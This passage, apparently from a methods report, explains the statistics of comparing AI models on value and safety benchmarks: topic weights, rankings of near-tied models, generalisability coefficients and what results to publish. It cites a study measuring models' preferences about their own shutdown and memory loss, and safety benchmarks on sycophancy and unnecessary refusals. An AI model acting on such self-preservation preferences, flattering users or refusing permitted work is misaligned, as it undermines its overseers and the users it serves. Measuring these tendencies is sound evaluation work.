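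One of the paper's practical examples also shows how easily an evaluator can choose the wrong weights. To find the best model for a legal chatbot, the researchers equally weighted law questions, reasoning questions and questions with free-form answers. This put Qwen3-30B first, ahead of Qwen3-Next-80B, which led under the general mix. But the reasoning and free-form questions could be about any subject. On the law questions alone, Llama 3 70B was the most accurate, at 67.7%, although it came fifth under both mixes. An evaluator could make the same mistake by building a "medical" value ranking from a mix of hospital dilemmas and general dilemmas about risk.

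Another comparison comes from document parsing, the task of turning images of pages into text. *RankShift* (Afolabi and Lee, 2026) ranked 16 systems separately on nine types of page, such as newspapers, textbooks and exam papers. Kendall's tau between two page types averaged 0.48, so about a quarter of the pairs of systems changed order. Tau was 0.80 between the rankings on the original pages and on scanned copies of the same pages. Content thus seems to have mattered more than image quality. But each page type had only about 150 pages on average, compared with 1,355 in the scanning test, so chance explains part of the difference.

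#### Near-tied models

Keeping the topic mix fixed doesn't make every comparison stable. In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) compared models from different families, such as Qwen, Llama and Gemma, whose scores on a benchmark differed by no more than one percentage point.

Models from one family do better on some questions than their general ability would predict, which psychometricians call differential item functioning. Zheng and Yang used models from half of the owners to find these questions, and kept the half of each benchmark with the smallest differences between families. They rescored the other owners' models on the kept questions, then swapped the two groups and repeated the process. They weighted the questions so that each subject and difficulty level kept its original share. For comparison, they drew 1,000 random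 subsets of the same size and composition.

| Benchmark | Near-tied pairs | Reversed on selected questions | Reversed on random questions (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 308 | 47.1% | 18.5% |
| BBH | 2,226 | 42.1% | 25.2% |
| MMLU | 3,235 | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| HellaSwag | 4,533 | 30.9% | 11.4% |
| WinoGrande | 5,574 | 33.8% | 34.7% |

On MMLU-Pro, the order of near-tied models on the selected questions was almost random. The overall rankings hardly changed, with a tau of 0.90 to 0.95 on every benchmark, because most pairs of models aren't nearly tied. On WinoGrande, selecting the questions made no difference, but random subsets still reversed the order of a third of the near-tied pairs.

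Differences between model families explain only part of the effect. In the four benchmarks where selection mattered, near-tied models from the same family also changed order about ten percentage points more often on the selected subsets than on random ones.

Zheng and Yang kept the subject shares constant, so their results show how much rankings can change when the topic mix stays the same, not the effect of changing the mix. Two similar models could rank in opposite orders on two dilemma pools that are both exactly half medical, because the pools contain different medical dilemmas. If model A chooses honesty in 61% of dilemmas and model B in 60.5%, an evaluator should call them tied unless there is evidence that the order holds on other dilemmas.

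### How many topics a comparison needs

Generalisability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and his colleagues set out in 1972, can help an evaluator decide whether to write more dilemmas or cover more topics. It divides the variation in scores according to its sources. For models tested on the same number of scenarios in each topic, the generalisability coefficient is

G = σ²m / (σ²m + σ²mt/nₜ + σ²e/(nₜ·nₛ))

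Here σ²m is the variance between the models' true overall rates, σ²mt is the variance from the model-by-topic interaction, and σ²e is the remaining variance from one scenario to the next. There are nₜ topics, with nₛ scenarios in each. G is the share of the variance in the observed scores that reflects lasting differences between models. If G is 1, new topics and scenarios would give the same differences, and if G is 0, the observed differences would be no help in predicting the results on another set.

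Suppose the three variances are 4, 12 and 100. Only their ratios matter. These ratios would fit a pool where the standard deviation is 10 percentage points for the models' true honesty rates, about 17 points for the interaction, and 50 points for a single yes-or-no choice.

| Topics | Scenarios per topic | G |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 200 | 0.69 |
| 7 | 400 | 0.70 |
| 14 | 200 | 0.82 |
| 14 | 100 | 0.81 |

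As with the design effect, adding topics helps, while adding scenarios from the same topics barely does. In the last row, the evaluator spreads the original 1,400 scenarios over 14 topics, which helps nearly as much as adding 1,400 scenarios on new topics.

The formula treats the topics as a sample from a wider set, as the cluster bootstrap does when it redraws whole domains. If a user cares only about those seven topics and weights them equally, the interaction no longer counts as error and G rises to 0.99.

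#### A rough estimate from PRISM

The interaction variance in this example is three times the variance between models, which may be too pessimistic. The published PRISM rates give a rough estimate for universalism, based on how differently the eight models' rates change between defence and the other domains. In that estimate, the interaction variance is about half the variance between models, so G for seven domains is about 0.93.

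That estimate depends heavily on Grok, whose universalism rate is far below the other models' rates. Without Grok, G falls to about 0.78 because the remaining models are more alike. The same pool can therefore be good enough to tell very different models apart but not similar ones. The estimate also uses the departures in only one domain, and counts any difference in how the models write their stories as a difference in their values.

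#### Changing the question format

*How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (Hung, 2026) applied the theory to AI preferences, but varied the question format instead of the topic. Hung asked eight models about 15 outcomes that would affect the models themselves, including shutdown and losing their memory between conversations. Each model answered in five formats, five times each. In one format, the model chose between two outcomes. Two others measured how severe an outcome had to be before the model gave up points to avoid it, with severity stated in numbers in one and in words in the other. In the last two, the model gave an exchange rate between outcomes or predicted its own choice.

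Hung found that 87.6% of the variance in preferences that distinguished one model from another depended on the format. Noise alone would produce some apparent dependence on format, so Hung also simulated data in which format had no effect. In those simulations, the share averaged 27.8% and never exceeded 44.2%, so the real effect is large even if 87.6% overstates it.

With five formats and five repeats, the generalisability coefficient was 0.348. Doubling the repeats would raise it to only 0.378, while doubling the formats would raise it to 0.516. Scenarios and topics follow the same pattern, because repeating one kind of measurement can't show whether another kind would give the same result.

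These figures cover only five of the eight models because the other three, including Claude Opus 4.8, gave too many answers that couldn't be scored. The formats may also measure different things. The choice and prediction formats had a correlation of 0.99, but the choice format did not correlate positively with either points-based format. A model could reasonably choose one outcome over another and still not give up points over either. Hung also notes that an error in the direction of one scale could explain some of the disagreement.

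Hung's questions were all about the treatment of AI systems, so the study can't show how much preferences would change with the topic. But it suggests that evaluators shouldn't compare one model's results from a forced-choice pool with another's from a different format, however carefully they standardise the topics.

#### Changing the benchmark

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six models on four safety benchmarks covering social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and unnecessary refusals. Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds, programs that split up a task or call the model several times. Gringras calculated how well a model's average over the four benchmarks and four set-ups would carry over to other benchmarks and set-ups.

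The coefficient was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.879, so the average could be useless or quite reliable. The calculation used only five models because Gemini 3 Pro lacked usable results for sycophancy. Dropping the sycophancy benchmark raised the coefficient to 0.58, while using the data from before the study's exclusions lowered it to 0.00. Adding benchmarks would make the average more reliable, but narrowing the interval also requires testing more models.

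The interaction between model and benchmark accounted for about 59% of the variance in the analysis, which is the most relevant figure for topic mix. Models that did well on one kind of safety test often didn't do well on another. But the benchmarks differed in task, difficulty and scoring as well as subject, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of topic either. To isolate it, an evaluator would have to vary the topic while keeping the values, format and scoring the same, and run the same dilemmas on enough models to estimate the interaction.

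Gringras argues that evaluators should report results for each model on each benchmark instead of relying on a single safety score. The argument applies equally to value rankings, since readers can't recover the separate results from an average.

### What a comparison should publish

For each topic, the evaluator should publish every model's win rates and the number of contests each rate is based on. In the example at the start of this section, a reader can tell from the four rates alone that A is more honest at work and B is more honest in medicine, and can calculate the 57% reversal share. If the models swap ranks between topics, the evaluator should say so before naming an overall winner.

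Evaluators should publish the topic weights with the overall scores, giving each topic's share of contests, which can differ from its share of dilemmas. They should also explain how they chose the weights and whether they did so before knowing the results. An evaluator who tries several mixes and reports only one can often choose which of two models with similar scores ranks higher.

The most useful data to release are each model's choice in every scenario, along with the topic labels, the seed, the author, the order of the options and the values assigned to each option. Others can then try different weights or groupings without running the models again, which matters most when a model is no longer available. Some evaluators keep their dilemmas secret so developers can't train models on them. They could still publish the choices and labels under anonymous scenario numbers, with a sample of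 the texts so readers can check the labelling.

With scenario-level choices, readers can also calculate an interval for the difference between two models, which can be much more informative than an interval for each. Suppose A and B answer the same 400 dilemmas, and A chooses honesty in 260 (65%) and B in 240 (60%). Their separate 95% intervals are 60.3% to 69.7% and 55.2% to 64.8%. These overlap, so a reader might conclude that the models can't be distinguished. If the two sets of answers were independent, the interval for the five-point difference would be about −2 to 12 points.

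But the models answered the same dilemmas, and in this example they agree on 320 of them. Of the other 80, A alone chooses honesty in 50 and B alone in 30. The dilemmas on which they agree don't affect the difference, and accounting for this narrows the interval to between 0.6 and 9.4 points, so A is probably more honest on dilemmas like these. Readers can't calculate this interval from the two overall rates alone, because it also depends on how often the models agree.

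When resampling, the evaluator should use the same redrawn dilemmas for both models so that their answers stay matched. Afolabi and Lee do this when two rankings use the same pages, and otherwise resample the pages separately for each ranking. The interval of 0.6 to 9.4 points assumes that the 400 dilemmas are independent, so a claim about topics in general would still need a cluster bootstrap.

Comparing many models on many values also produces some apparent differences by chance. Eight models and ten values give 280 pairwise comparisons, and about 14 of the 95% intervals would exclude zero even if the models were identical. The evaluator should either widen the intervals to allow for this or name the few comparisons of interest before running the models.
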